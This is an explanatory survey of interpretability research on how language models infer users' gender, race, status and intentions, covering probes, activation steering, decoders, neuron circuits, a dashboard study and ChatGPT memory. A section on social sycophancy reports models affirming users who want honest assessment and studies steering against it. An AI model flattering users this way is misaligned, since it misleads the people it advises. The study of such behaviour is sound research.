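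When users said nothing about their identity, stereotyped topics often led the probe to choose the stereotyped group. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe chose "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian items, compared with 7.4% of those with neutral items. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 24.6% and zero. Yet when asked directly, no model named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time. The stereotypes showed up more in answers to indirect questions. For example, after one conversation with stereotypically Asian items, Llama wrote a festival story featuring Korean street food and K-pop.

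Stating an identity reduced the effect of stereotypes without removing it. Gemma did worst, with its probe choosing the stereotyped group in 56–74% of cases and the stated group in only 24–39% for non-binary users, white users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. Llama's probe matched the stated identity more often but still got the gender wrong in up to 38.6% of cases. Gemma's answers to indirect questions were also affected, mentioning the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often than after neutral topics.

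To correct the models, the researchers shifted the models' representations in ten layers towards the group the user had stated. That group's name then became the most likely continuation in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups it did so in every conversation. The models also mentioned the stated group much more often.

The correction looks less complete given how the study measured it. The probes were trained at the end of the appended sentence, just where the model would name the group, and the study counted how often the model named the group. The push may have made the model more likely to say that word as much as it changed the model's representation of the user. As N grew, Gemma's answers mentioned the group more often, until they consisted of nothing else. Counting mentions of "man" also doesn't show whether a man who likes designing clothes got good advice on designing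 them, which is presumably what he wants.

Pushing activations towards the "no information" class, meant for users who had stated nothing, mostly failed. Answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before. One possible reason is that the direction for this class represented bare greetings such as "Hi". Adding the direction of a bare greeting doesn't remove "Asian" from an activation, and later tokens can still attend to the miso soup in the text.

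A direction learned from plain introductions may also miss much of what a model infers in ordinary chats. When Holmov and colleagues trained similar probes on explicit cues, the probes had a macro F1 of 0.98–0.99 on text of the same kind but only 0.39–0.43 on real conversations. The labels for the real conversations were the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user, so how little real users reveal doesn't fully explain the drop.

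### Salary advice and book recommendations

A follow-up to *What gives you away*, also from August 2026, tested whether a model's impression of its user affects its advice. In Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B, steering towards higher socioeconomic status raised salary recommendations by 141%, which would turn a recommendation of $60,000 into one of about $145,000. The models also recommended higher salaries to men and used less motivational language when a woman asked whether to apply for a job.

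The salary figure is striking but hard to interpret, because the published results include neither the strength of the push nor a comparison with pushes in random directions. The high-status direction may also represent expensive things in general. If the same push also raised the model's estimate of what a used bicycle costs, the higher salaries would be weak evidence that the direction represents the user's status.

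The next tests used GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. Their developers don't release the weights, so these tests could vary only the text. In one test, a user mentioned Aspen and boarding school over several turns, while another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both asked the same salary question. Gemini suggested about $147,500 to the first user and $145,000 to the second, a difference of 2%. Asked afterwards what the users already earned, Gemini estimated $800,000 to $1 million for the first and around $85,000 for the second. Claude showed the same pattern, and GPT declined to name a figure.

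Names had little effect on practical advice either. When asked to invent characters, the models gave José an income of about $42,000 and Wei about $111,000. But when users with those names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed an income of $4,000 a month for all of them. In all 40 replies about chest symptoms, the models advised the user to take the symptoms seriously, whatever their name.

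Recommendations for books and travel were different. A cheerful request with an emoji led the model to recommend more romance novels, and a blunt one led to more science fiction and thrillers. When asked later, the model said the cheerful user was probably a woman. The author guesses that training left these associations in frontier models but limited where they affect replies, so they influence matters of taste more than decisions where using them would be discrimination.

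That is plausible, but the comparison between small and large models is unfair because the small models' activations were steered, while the large models received ordinary cues in the text. The gap between 141% and 2% could come entirely from this difference in method. Giving the small models the Aspen conversation without steering would help settle this. The later estimates also have a weakness, since Gemini may have inferred the users' incomes only when the author asked. An emoji might also suggest light reading directly, without any inference about gender.

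### Pushes that no conversation would produce

The results so far depend on steering the model to an activation it could plausibly reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this fails. Suppose a model's natural activations for one category fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, we get (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. They found that three common methods, including a push along a difference of means, move activations outside their natural range.

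Some departures are harmless because the later layers ignore them, like the gender coordinate with a weight of zero. Others can activate parts of the network that ordinary text never activates, and the output may still look as the researcher expected. This could have happened with the Hawaii answer. The experiment shows that a push can make the model deny that direct flights exist, but not that the model would ever do so for a real user who seemed poor.

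The turbulence example in *What gives you away* shows how a push can overshoot. The emoji had lowered the logit for male from about +2.0 to −2.2. Steering back towards male removed the extra reassurance from the reply, but it raised the logit to +6.2, a reading of 0.998 male. That push was twice as large as needed to undo the emoji's effect, and the resulting reading was further towards male than the one for "As a dad of three". A push that stopped at +2.0 would have tested whether the emoji's own effect on the gender reading caused the extra reassurance.

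Researchers can check whether a change makes activations unnatural. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared changed and unchanged activations in Gemma 3 and found cosines above 0.99 and lengths within about 10% of the original, both within the natural range. It also made the same kind of change at two neighbouring tokens. The activations departed from normal equally at both, but the change restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence at one token and none at the other, so the departure alone can't explain the effect. Where activations lie on a curve, researchers can also move them along it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) does this by keeping every intermediate point on the fitted surface.

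### Random directions

Any push of the same size might change the answer. To test this, Holmov and colleagues steered between 86 pairs of attribute values, such as male and female, with 50 test items for each pair. In Llama-3.1-8B, random vectors changed 13% of the answers, only eight percentage points fewer than shifting the full activation. Without the random control, shifting the full activation might have seemed modestly successful.

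Models also differ in how easily random changes to their representations affect their output. Random vectors changed 27% of Qwen3-8B's answers, about half as many as shifts of the compressed 128-number representation did. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) likewise found that random changes made some larger Qwen models drift towards English. A success rate therefore needs a random-vector baseline from the same model.

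To rule out that a push also changes related concepts, researchers have to measure what else changes, as Holmov and colleagues did with answers about other attributes. Comparing it with a push in a random direction isn't enough, because a random direction is unlikely to point towards any of those concepts. Researchers can also compare it with a push along an unrelated attribute. In Holmov and colleagues' study, changing the user's inferred intent affected how often Llama refused harmful requests, while an equal push along the gender direction had about as little effect as a random one.

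### What happens without a push

Even a clean, specific effect shows only that a direction can change the output, not that the model normally uses it. Fuentes and Mueller (2026) illustrate the difference in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* They computed a direction for expertise by subtracting the average activation for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from the average for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years". Pushing activations along this direction made the answers of Gemma and Llama models harder to read, as expected for an expert user, and pushing them the other way made the answers easier to read.

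They then left the activations alone and changed only how users described themselves. Mentioning race or gender shifted the expertise reading in some models but barely changed the reading level of the answers. Socioeconomic status affected both. The race and gender result is somewhat uncertain because the paper's text describes differences in the expertise reading, but a figure caption reports none that were significant.

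In a clearer example, the models read 111 résumés for an IT job, so the person represented was a candidate rather than the user. Pushing Llama-3-8B's representation towards expertise raised the hiring rate from 95.3% to 98.9%, and the opposite push cut it to 41.2%. But without any push, rejected candidates often had higher expertise readings than accepted ones, so the direction didn't explain the model's normal decisions even though pushing along it could change them.

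Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, come closer to testing normal use because they start from the change that cues produce in the activations. GPT-4o wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, one with a demographic cue in each user turn and one with neutral fillers. Every conversation ended with a request for five films. They subtracted the neutral conversation's activation from the cued conversation's and compared the length of that difference with how far the recommendations had shifted. They chose the layers by activation patching, which copies activations from one conversation into the other to see where this changes the output.

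Cues associated with Black users and with children shifted the recommendations in all five models tested, but cues associated with White users did not shift them in any. For Black cues, the correlation between the internal difference and the shift in film plots ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the models. The highest of the study's 80 correlations was 0.87, for Asian cues in Llama. For White cues, which produced almost no shift to predict, the correlation with film plots never exceeded 0.34.

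They also removed the average difference while the model wrote its reply, by subtracting from each activation its projection onto that direction. This requires no choice of N and tests whether the model needs the information. Removing the difference could suppress a cue's influence, often better than instructing the model to ignore demographics, and largely preserved performance on general benchmarks. Whether other cues kept their influence depended heavily on the model and the attribute.

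This is strong evidence that the models use something the cues put into the activations, but that something may not be a belief about the user. A mention of Kwanzaa adds the topic of Kwanzaa as well as a hint about who is writing, and the average difference contains both. Removing that difference could stop the model from recommending films about Black families only because it removes the topic. If mentioning a friend's Kwanzaa party changed the recommendations as much as mentioning the user's own, the topic would be the better explanation.

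### Which controls answer which doubt

| Doubt | Control | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Any push of that size would do | Random directions of equal length | Holmov and colleagues; *Steering the Language Axis* |
| The push carries other concepts along | Measure other attributes, or push along an unrelated one | Holmov and colleagues |
| The activation leaves its natural range | Compare its length and angle with natural ones | *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* |
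| The model doesn't normally use the direction | Insert or remove the difference that a real change in the text makes | Robbani; Yan and colleagues |

Neither Bouchaud and Ramaciotti nor Neplenbroek and colleagues report testing random directions for comparison, and the main text of Chen and colleagues' 2024 paper doesn't describe such a test. The effects in these studies are gradual or clearly stereotyped, so they probably don't come from disruption alone. But they could still come from changing a related concept or from pushing the model's representation unnaturally far.

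Patching activations from one real person's conversation into another's would avoid much of the artificiality, but researchers would then need to check whether the model's advice changed. *What gives you away* patched activations between versions of a message but measured only the probe's reading. Holmov and colleagues came closest, since many of the activations they passed to the second copy of the model came from real conversations, but they mainly measured what that copy said about the user rather than its advice. Researchers can also use a decoder to choose the push, by changing the activation until the decoder describes a different user. That push needs the same controls.

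## Reading the user model in words and in smaller parts

A linear probe predicts a single attribute, which a researcher has to choose before training it. A probe for age can't reveal that the model represents the user as a nurse. To find that out, a researcher would have to think of testing for occupation, collect labelled conversations and train another probe. A *decoder* is more flexible because it is a second language model that receives the first model's activations and answers questions about them in words.

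Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) call this task LatentQA. They train the decoder on activations paired with questions and answers, much as developers train a model to answer questions about images. The decoder can then take questions that were not in its training data, such as "What does the model think the user does for a living?"

### Judging a model's assumptions by its replies

Training a decoder requires correct answers, but nobody can look up what a model assumes about its user. The user's real attributes are a poor substitute, because the model may have guessed wrong. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation Transluce, takes the answers from the model's behaviour. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model recommends a renewal centre in Tokyo, it has treated the user as someone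 who lives in Japan, whether or not that is true. Choi and colleagues call this the model's *revealed belief*, where "belief" means only an assumption that shows in the replies.

To measure it, they add a follow-up request to the conversation and generate several replies. GPT-4.1-mini then judges which value of the attribute each reply assumes, with "none of the above" as an option. They average its probabilities.

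The follow-up request can distort the measurement. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whatever the conversation had been about. Another problem is that the model tends to assume by default that users are American.

### Eighty attributes and a row of question marks

The training set, SynthSys, covers 80 attributes, such as exercise frequency and marital status, each with 3 to 20 possible values. For every value, it includes system prompts (instructions a chatbot receives before the conversation) that reveal the value, for instance by saying that the user is a mother of two. It also includes user messages whose best answer depends on the attribute. One example pairs a system prompt about someone who exercises a few times a month with the question "How many calories should I be eating per day?"

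Choi and colleagues kept a pair only if the model's reply revealed the intended value, meaning that value was the most probable one and its probability exceeded the model's default by more than 0.01. Suppose the model assumes an American user with probability 0.80 when the system prompt is empty. A prompt that says the user is American must then raise the probability above 0.81. Otherwise, the reply reflects only the default. The filter kept 78,964 of 399,232 pairs for Llama 3.1 8B and 109,514 of 421,632 for the 70B version. Some of the rejected pairs were badly written. In others, the model had the information but didn't visibly use it.

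The decoder starts as a copy of the model it will read. Its input is a row of question marks, one for each token of the user's message, followed by a question in ordinary words. As the decoder processes the question marks, the researchers patch in the activations saved from the original conversation. Training adjusts a small set of added weights to make the correct answer more likely.

The saved activations come only from the user's message, not from the system prompt. In the calorie example, the decoder must therefore recover the exercise habit from activations at words about calories. Those activations can contain information about the habit only because attention carried it over from the system prompt.

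The main training set excludes six attributes, including gender, age group and religion. If the decoder can read these, it has learned something that generalizes beyond the 74 attributes it was trained on.

### Matching the model's belief instead of the truth

The hardest test used real conversations from PRISM. For Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder's answer matched the user's true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the model was asked directly. The decoder's answer matched the model's revealed belief about the user's gender 73% of the time. Choi and colleagues measured this belief by having the model write a short Wikipedia-style biography box and an obituary for the user, and they kept only the conversations where both implied the same gender.

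A reading's match with Llama's belief matters more than its match with the user's true attributes because the aim is to learn about the model. If Llama treats a woman who asks about engine repairs as a man, a reading of "female" misreports Llama's belief even though it is true of her, and anyone relying on it would expect the wrong kind of reply. A probe trained on users' true attributes learns to give readings like this whenever the activations contain enough information, and Choi and colleagues found that such a probe predicted Llama's revealed belief less well than the decoder did.

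The 73% should be judged against the accuracy of always guessing the more common belief. A probe trained on revealed beliefs would also be harder to beat than one trained on true gender. Choi and colleagues trained both kinds, but they claim an advantage only over the probes trained on true gender.

The comparison with probes is uneven in other ways too. The decoder read every token of the user's last message, while the probes read only the five fixed tokens that introduce the chatbot's reply. But some of the probes had trained on PRISM, which the decoder had never seen. A decoder trained on all 80 attributes still did better than those probes on attributes other than gender.

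For the 70B model, the decoder matched users' true gender 47% of the time. Asking the model directly scored 26% in free text and 6% with multiple-choice options. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable. The 70B model probably didn't answer the question, since actually guessing between male and female would score far higher than 6%. The decoder's 47% is no better than one would expect from always naming the larger group, which scored 49.8% on PRISM's users in the study of topics as proxies. Its lead over direct questions is therefore weak evidence that it could tell men from women. The decoder may still have read the 70B model's beliefs correctly, but the researchers couldn't check it against revealed beliefs because every follow-up request they tried with this model was heavily biased.

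### A good reader can still steer badly

Researchers can also use a decoder to change a model's assumption about its user. Choi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write ten questions and the answers they wanted the decoder to give, for example that the user lives in Lebanon instead of Switzerland. They then adjusted the activations in 20 small steps, each in the direction that made the decoder more likely to give those answers. They put the adjusted activations back into the original model and measured its revealed belief again.

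One decoder read layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and received those activations at its own first layer. A second read every layer and received each layer's activations at the same depth. Neither was clearly better at reading. When used for steering, both soon gave the answers they were being pushed towards, but only the decoder that read all layers reliably changed the model's replies. With the single-layer decoder, the model mostly went on treating the user as before.

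As with probes, a push can change the reading through features that the model doesn't use. Changing all the layers also gives the researcher more influence over the model than changing one. But access to every layer isn't enough to steer well. A decoder that read the keys and values of every attention step, instead of the residual stream, read about as well as the layer 15 decoder and steered as poorly. Another, trained on Pan and colleagues' more general data, read users' descriptions of themselves almost perfectly but was still worse at steering.

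Even the decoder that read all layers was less accurate for some attributes than for others. For gender, its answers closely followed the model's behaviour throughout the 20 steps. For attributes such as country, the model usually ended up with the intended belief, but the decoder's answers were a less accurate guide to the model's belief at the intermediate steps.

A separate test changed the model without using the decoder. The researchers identified sets of 8 to 26 neurons that influenced whether Llama treated a user as French, Indian or South Korean. They then increased the activity of the French set while the model processed a message about starting the day with kimchi stew. The model became more likely to write "France" in the biography box, and both decoders' answers shifted with it, although neither decoder had been trained on such interventions. So the layer-15 decoder reads information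 that affects the model's output, even though the decoder's gradients are a poor guide to changing that information.

### Tracing a gender guess to single neurons

The method for finding those neurons comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A neuron is one unit in a layer's feed-forward network that outputs a single number. The researchers start from the word the model is about to produce and work backwards, estimating how much each neuron contributed to that word's score. They multiply the neuron's activity by the rate at which the score changes with it, using a simplified version of the network that makes the rate easier to compute. Neurons that contribute at least 0.5% make up the *circuit*.

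This works well on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The circuit had 257 neurons, including groups for Texas and for saying a capital. In most of the 50 questions tested, changing the activity of one neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

To study user gender, Arora and colleagues had to build a dataset they call "relatively contrived", because the method needs an output word to start from and models seldom name the user's gender. In each example, the user mentions something stereotyped, such as lifting heavy weights at the gym, and asks for a Wikipedia biography box. The researchers write the start of the model's reply, up to "gender =", so the next word has to be a gender.

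The table shows some of the neurons they found. Separation is the AUC for distinguishing this gender from the others using the neuron's contribution. The last two columns give the neuron's average contribution for this gender and for the others.

| Gender | Layer and neuron | Automatic description | Separation | This gender | Other genders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 25 / 5082 | a gender indicator | 0.90 | 5.0% | 2.3% |
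| Male | 24 / 4684 | specific gender markers | 1.00 | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| Non-binary | 18 / 7765 | gender identity and pronouns | 1.00 | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Non-binary | 23 / 7782 | the words "for" and "as" | 1.00 | 6.7% | 1.1% |
| Non-binary | 9 / 4255 | none | 0.01 | 9.7% | 13.5% |

Some of these neurons have descriptions that fit, which suggests that the guess depends partly on neurons with a recognisable role. Others may have little to do with the user. The neuron in the last row is one of twelve that are active on every dataset. Arora and colleagues normally leave these twelve out because they seem to carry no information about the task. Seven of the 16 neurons listed for non-binary users come from this group. They contribute less when the answer is "non-binary", perhaps only because other neurons contribute more. Another neuron, listed for both male and non-binary users, responds to the word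 "gender", which appears in the biography box itself.

The circuit therefore shows how Llama fills in a gender field after a stereotyped hint. Advice about a spreadsheet contains no such field, and different neurons could produce it. Arora and colleagues also found that the model doesn't store its inferences about the user at any fixed token, which makes them hard to locate in an ordinary conversation. This agrees with the finding that Qwen3-32B has no slot reserved for its user.

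### Forcing the reading through sixteen concepts

A decoder's answer comes with no explanation. If it reports that the model assumes a female user, nobody can see which part of the activation led to that answer. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, address this by putting a narrow passage between the model and the decoder. An encoder turns each activation a into

a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b)

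The rows of W_enc are 32,768 directions, called concepts. The encoder scores the activation on each concept and adjusts the scores by b, then TopK sets all but the 16 highest to zero. W_emb turns those 16 scores back into a vector, which is all the decoder receives for that token. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to fit a particular answer.

Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder on ordinary web text, with no questions about users. The encoder received Llama's activations for 16 tokens, and the decoder had to predict the next 16. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on 78 of the SynthSys attributes, holding out gender and age. When the first stage used at least 36 million tokens of web text, the decoder read gender and age about as accurately as a LatentQA decoder that received the whole activation. Sixteen concepts per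 token were therefore enough for this task, but removing that limit more than tripled the decoder's success on one of the study's tests, which involved disguised requests for dangerous instructions.

The concepts can be inspected, but they don't always make sense. In one example, the system prompt described the user as a woman, her message was about brain fog, and the active concepts included one for words such as "her", "girl" and "she". In another, the system prompt implied that the user was male, and the relevant concepts responded to the names "Jeff" and "Luis". These might work as a general sign of maleness, but someone checking the reading would have to guess that.

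Agreement between a concept and the decoder can also be weaker evidence than it looks. When Llama refused harmful requests, the decoder cited legal liability about half the time, and in 48 of 50 cases a concept related to legal matters was among the most active. But that concept's description also mentions full stops. If the concept is active on most punctuated text, finding it in 48 refusals does little to support the decoder's answer. Huang and colleagues could have checked this by counting how often the concept is active when Llama answers harmless requests.

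### What the model assumes the user wants

Models also make assumptions about why someone is writing. A person who asks "Was I wrong to skip my friend's wedding?" might want a verdict or comfort. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) argue that such assumptions help explain *social sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to affirm users who ask for an honest assessment.

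Researchers asked models to describe the user's likely state of mind. On three collections of personal questions, the most common two-word phrase in the answers was "seeking validation". The phrase appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's answers and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's for Reddit forum posts whose writers had behaved badly. The researchers also had models score nine assumptions about each user from 0 to 1, such as that the user wanted emotional support, wanted information or was right.

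A model may form these stated assumptions only because someone asked, so they can differ from its revealed beliefs. Stating them can also change the model's later replies, which were sometimes more sycophantic after it had given its scores.

Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the scores from the activations of two Llama models, then steered along the probes' directions. The replies became more validating when they strengthened the assumption that the user wanted validation or support, and less validating when they strengthened the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help. Contrary to their prediction, steering towards "this user wants objectivity" made the replies more hedged, perhaps because the model became less willing to give an opinion.

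Steering had little effect on *factual sycophancy*, where a model gives in to a user's wrong answer to a trivia question. Cheng and colleagues point out that changing a model's assumption about the user can't give it knowledge it lacks.

They also compared steering along the assumptions with steering along probes trained directly on sycophantic replies. Both reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, but steering along the assumptions lowered an automatic rating of reply quality by at most about 10%, compared with more than 50% for the direct method. They take this as a sign that the assumption comes before the sycophancy and helps to cause it. That is plausible, but the direct probes may have found worse directions.

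It is also unclear whose assumptions the probes read. Many of them learned to predict GPT-4o's or Gemini's scores from Llama's activations. Even for Llama 8B, the scores that worked best came from the 70B version, because the 8B model's own scores were too poor. Such a probe finds what a more capable model would infer from the message, which Llama 8B may never have inferred. The steering results show that the direction affects the replies, whatever it represents. Cheng and colleagues call "assumptions" a shorthand and don't claim that these are beliefs.

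They attribute the assumptions to models having learned from conversations between people. When crowdworkers read messages phrased to seek reassurance, they expected emotional support or reassurance in 94% of cases if the message was for another person, but in 58% if it was for an AI. Models gave the same kind of message average validation-seeking scores above 0.72. The study doesn't test whether training on human conversation caused these scores.

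### Reading the activations or guessing

A decoder is also a language model that has learned stereotypes. It might recover the words "miso soup" from the activations and infer that the user is Asian, even if the model it is reading made no such inference. The risk is greater when the decoder starts as a copy of that model, as in the Transluce study, because both have learned the same associations. The decoder's own guess will then often match the model's revealed belief, which could account for some of the 73% agreement on PRISM.

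The simplest check on a decoder is to give a language model the text instead of the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) did this on a common set of tests and found that the text alone worked as well as the decoders or better. It also describes an *inversion* test, in which one model reconstructs the original text from the activations and another answers questions from the reconstruction. If this works as well as the decoder, the decoder may only be recovering the text and interpreting it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that decoders also often report facts from their own knowledge, whether or not the model being read has that knowledge.

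For user models, the text is an unusually strong alternative explanation for a decoder's answers, because it contains every cue the model had. A better test keeps the text the same and changes what the model assumes, as the experiment with the French neurons did. The message still mentioned kimchi, so a decoder that was only recovering the text would have kept answering "South Korea". The Transluce decoder's answers shifted towards France, which is the best evidence that it reads something the model uses. However, the experiment covered only three countries and used stereotyped messages.

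Researchers could also train a model to infer something unusual about people, for instance that those who like miso soup are Scottish, and apply a decoder that was not trained on this link. If the decoder answered "Scottish" for a user who likes miso soup, the answer could come only from the activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains general-purpose decoders on several kinds of task and uses the same principle to test them on information absent from the input text.

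Newer decoders don't need a list of questions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the *natural language autoencoder*, in which one language model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, so a description might mention an assumption about the user that no researcher thought to ask about. But the descriptions also contain false statements about the conversation, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that these don't become rarer with training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims and extended the method to several layers and tokens at once, which should help with inferences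 that have no fixed location. They also found that long training can make a decoder worse at some tasks an auditor would want it for.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses a more cautious method, which first reconstructs the text and then answers questions from the reconstruction. A person can then see whether a reading of "female" is based on the words "my husband" or on an invented detail. But the method can report only what the reconstructed text supports, and a user model may include a conclusion that appears nowhere in the text.

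Decoders can also miss things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots, where a concept is present in the activations but a fine-tuned decoder fails to put it into words. A decoder may therefore report that the model has assumed nothing about a user's income when it has. A linear probe for income on the same activations could show whether the information is there.

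## Showing the reading to the user

To show these readings to the person in the conversation, software has to compute them after every message, present them in a form the person can understand, and offer a way to object. Chen and colleagues built a prototype that does this, TalkTuner, using their 2024 probes for Llama-2-Chat-13B.

### From a projection to a bar

TalkTuner has a chat window on the right and a dashboard on the left, with a line each for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. All four start as "unknown". As the conversation proceeds, the software computes σ(⟨x, θ⟩) with the reading probe for each category and displays each attribute's highest-scoring category as a bar with a percentage. The user can open a menu to see the other categories.

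When the user points at a bar, two arrows appear, one to pin the category at 100% and the other to pin it at 0%. The chatbot can then rewrite its last answer, and the dashboard flags the change. While a category is pinned, the software steers the model by adding the control probe's direction to the activations. Reading and steering use different directions, so the 100% on a pinned bar is the user's setting, and the reading probe might give a different number for the shifted activation.

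Users could type "I am a man" instead. Chen and colleagues object that this would put personal details in the chat history, which a company may store and use for training. They also worry that the statement would stop influencing the model in a long conversation. Three participants in their user study noticed that the readings changed often and no longer reflected what they had said at the start.

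### Nineteen people try it

The study had 19 participants, 11 women and 8 men, of whom 16 were students or researchers. Each asked for advice on choosing an outfit for a friend's birthday party, planning a trip and making an exercise plan. They used the chat alone for one task, the chat with readings for another, and the chat with readings and controls for the third. Chen and colleagues didn't ask participants about their socioeconomic status, so they compared only the other readings with what participants reported about themselves.

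After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, and some participants were surprised that so little text was enough. But this score doesn't show that the readings could tell people apart, because the participants were very similar. All had a degree, and 17 were aged 18 to 34. A dashboard that always showed "adult", "college and beyond" and "female" would have been right about 86% of the time, assuming that the two oldest participants were under 65. The comparison is rough because some conversations ended before the sixth turn.

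The probes' accuracy in classifying gender, averaged over all turns, was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. The probes misclassified three of the six women whose conversations went beyond four turns as male. One had asked for camping ideas, one had mentioned enjoying outdoor activities, and one had said "I don't own any dresses". The sample is too small to establish a difference between men and women, but the errors are consistent with the male default seen in Llama-3.2-3B.

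A reading could be wrong about the user and still correctly show what the chatbot assumed. The dashboard showed one man as female while the chatbot kept suggesting dresses to him. Chen and colleagues saw this kind of agreement between the reading and the chatbot's behavior several times. As with decoders, matching the chatbot's assumption matters more here than being accurate about the person.

Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it had read them correctly. The controls could also undermine trust, because nearly half of the participants found biased answers. When one man set his socioeconomic status to low, the ten-day Maldives itinerary he had asked for was cut to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. One woman said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer "didn't actually match my profile".

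As with the Hawaii answer, the pin may have pushed the activation further than any real conversation would, so the shorter trip may not be what a poorer user would get. If the chatbot chooses its words partly at random, the plan might also have changed without the pin. Regenerating the answer several times with the same settings would show users how much variation to expect.

Five participants found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred, and seven had privacy concerns, including about targeted advertising. One pointed out that a poor person might dislike having to set their own status to "low". Even so, participants wanted to see the readings in future, with an average rating of 6.11 out of 7. They were significantly more willing to use the dashboard than the plain chat. Chen and colleagues randomised the order of the tasks but don't report randomising the order of the interfaces,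 so practice or novelty may have contributed to that preference.

### What the percentage means

Suppose the dashboard shows "older adult, 60%". At best, 60% is the share of older adults among training conversations with similar scores. The probe learned from invented conversations, a quarter of them with older adults, so the figure doesn't mean that the user has a 60% chance of being over 64. It also doesn't mean that the chatbot would say it was 60% sure.

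If only 5% of a chatbot's users are over 64, a probe reading of 60% for that age group corresponds to a probability of 19%. The starting odds in the training data were 1 to 3, and 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1, so the activation raised the odds by a factor of 4.5. For the chatbot's users, the starting odds are 1 to 19, and multiplying by 4.5 gives 0.24 to 1, or 19%. Even this estimate assumes that the probe's percentages were accurate on its training data and that real older adults write like the invented ones.

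The number also depends on how the researchers built the probe, including the penalty on its weights. Because each category has a separate probe, the bar for the top category can hide another that also scores above 50%. The probes lack the "no information" class that Neplenbroek and colleagues used, so one category always scores highest. Weaver (2025) notes in *Inside the Black Box* that even "Hi, how are you?" might move TalkTuner's age reading from child to adolescent or adult.

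The percentage can also conflict with what the chatbot says. A dashboard could show "female" beside a reply in which the chatbot declines to guess the user's gender. When Chen and colleagues asked Llama-2-Chat-13B for the gender of users in their synthetic conversations, it refused to guess in 88% of cases and was right in 10%. The reading probe was right in 94%. In one example, the researchers converted the activations at each layer into the word the model would have produced there. The correct gender appeared in the intermediate layers, but the last two layers replaced it.

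If the percentage is meant to describe the person, about 60% of real users with a reading of 60% should belong to the category. If it is meant to describe the chatbot's assumption about the person, researchers should compare it with the chatbot's replies, as Choi and colleagues did with revealed beliefs. Lowering a reading from 60% to 19% because older users are rare might make it more accurate about the person but less accurate about the assumption. The user study measured how often the displayed category was right, which doesn't test the percentages in either sense.

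Chen and colleagues compare their dashboard to early fuel gauges, which swung wildly as the car moved but still showed whether there was any fuel. A label such as "leaning older" would reflect the dashboard's imprecision better than a percentage would.

### What users of commercial chatbots can see

ChatGPT's users can inspect its memory, but not its activations. In 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* introduced a new version of a background process that builds memories from many conversations, along with a summary that users can read and correct. The summary is incomplete, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped the reply.

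*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the widely reported finding that ChatGPT creates 96% of its memories without being asked. The study covers 2,050 memories from the donated histories of 80 users. A program searched the message before each memory for words such as "remember" and "save", and found them in 4% of cases. It would have missed requests phrased in other ways, but larger samples give similar results. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) covers 1,057 users from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Its search allowed for misspellings and included several languages, and still found that over 95% of memories were automatic. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* puts the figure at 99.4% of 12,112 memories, though this sample may overlap with Zaman and Hoque's.

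Dash and colleagues found psychological information in 52% of the memories, mostly about what users wanted. They also report that 84% are directly grounded in what users said, but that figure appears to be the average share of a memory's words that occur in the user's history, including earlier memories. In their other measure, which is easier to interpret, GPT-4o judged that 77% of memories stated or paraphrased something from the history, 14% followed logically from it, and 9% had weak support or none. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana."

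Most memories repeat what people have said, whereas a user model can include things they never mentioned. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that infers such things from exported ChatGPT histories. In their example, the tool infers from a request for help with a sick-leave note that the user may feel pressure to work while ill, with a confidence of 78%. This percentage comes from a language model that has read the text, not from a probe.

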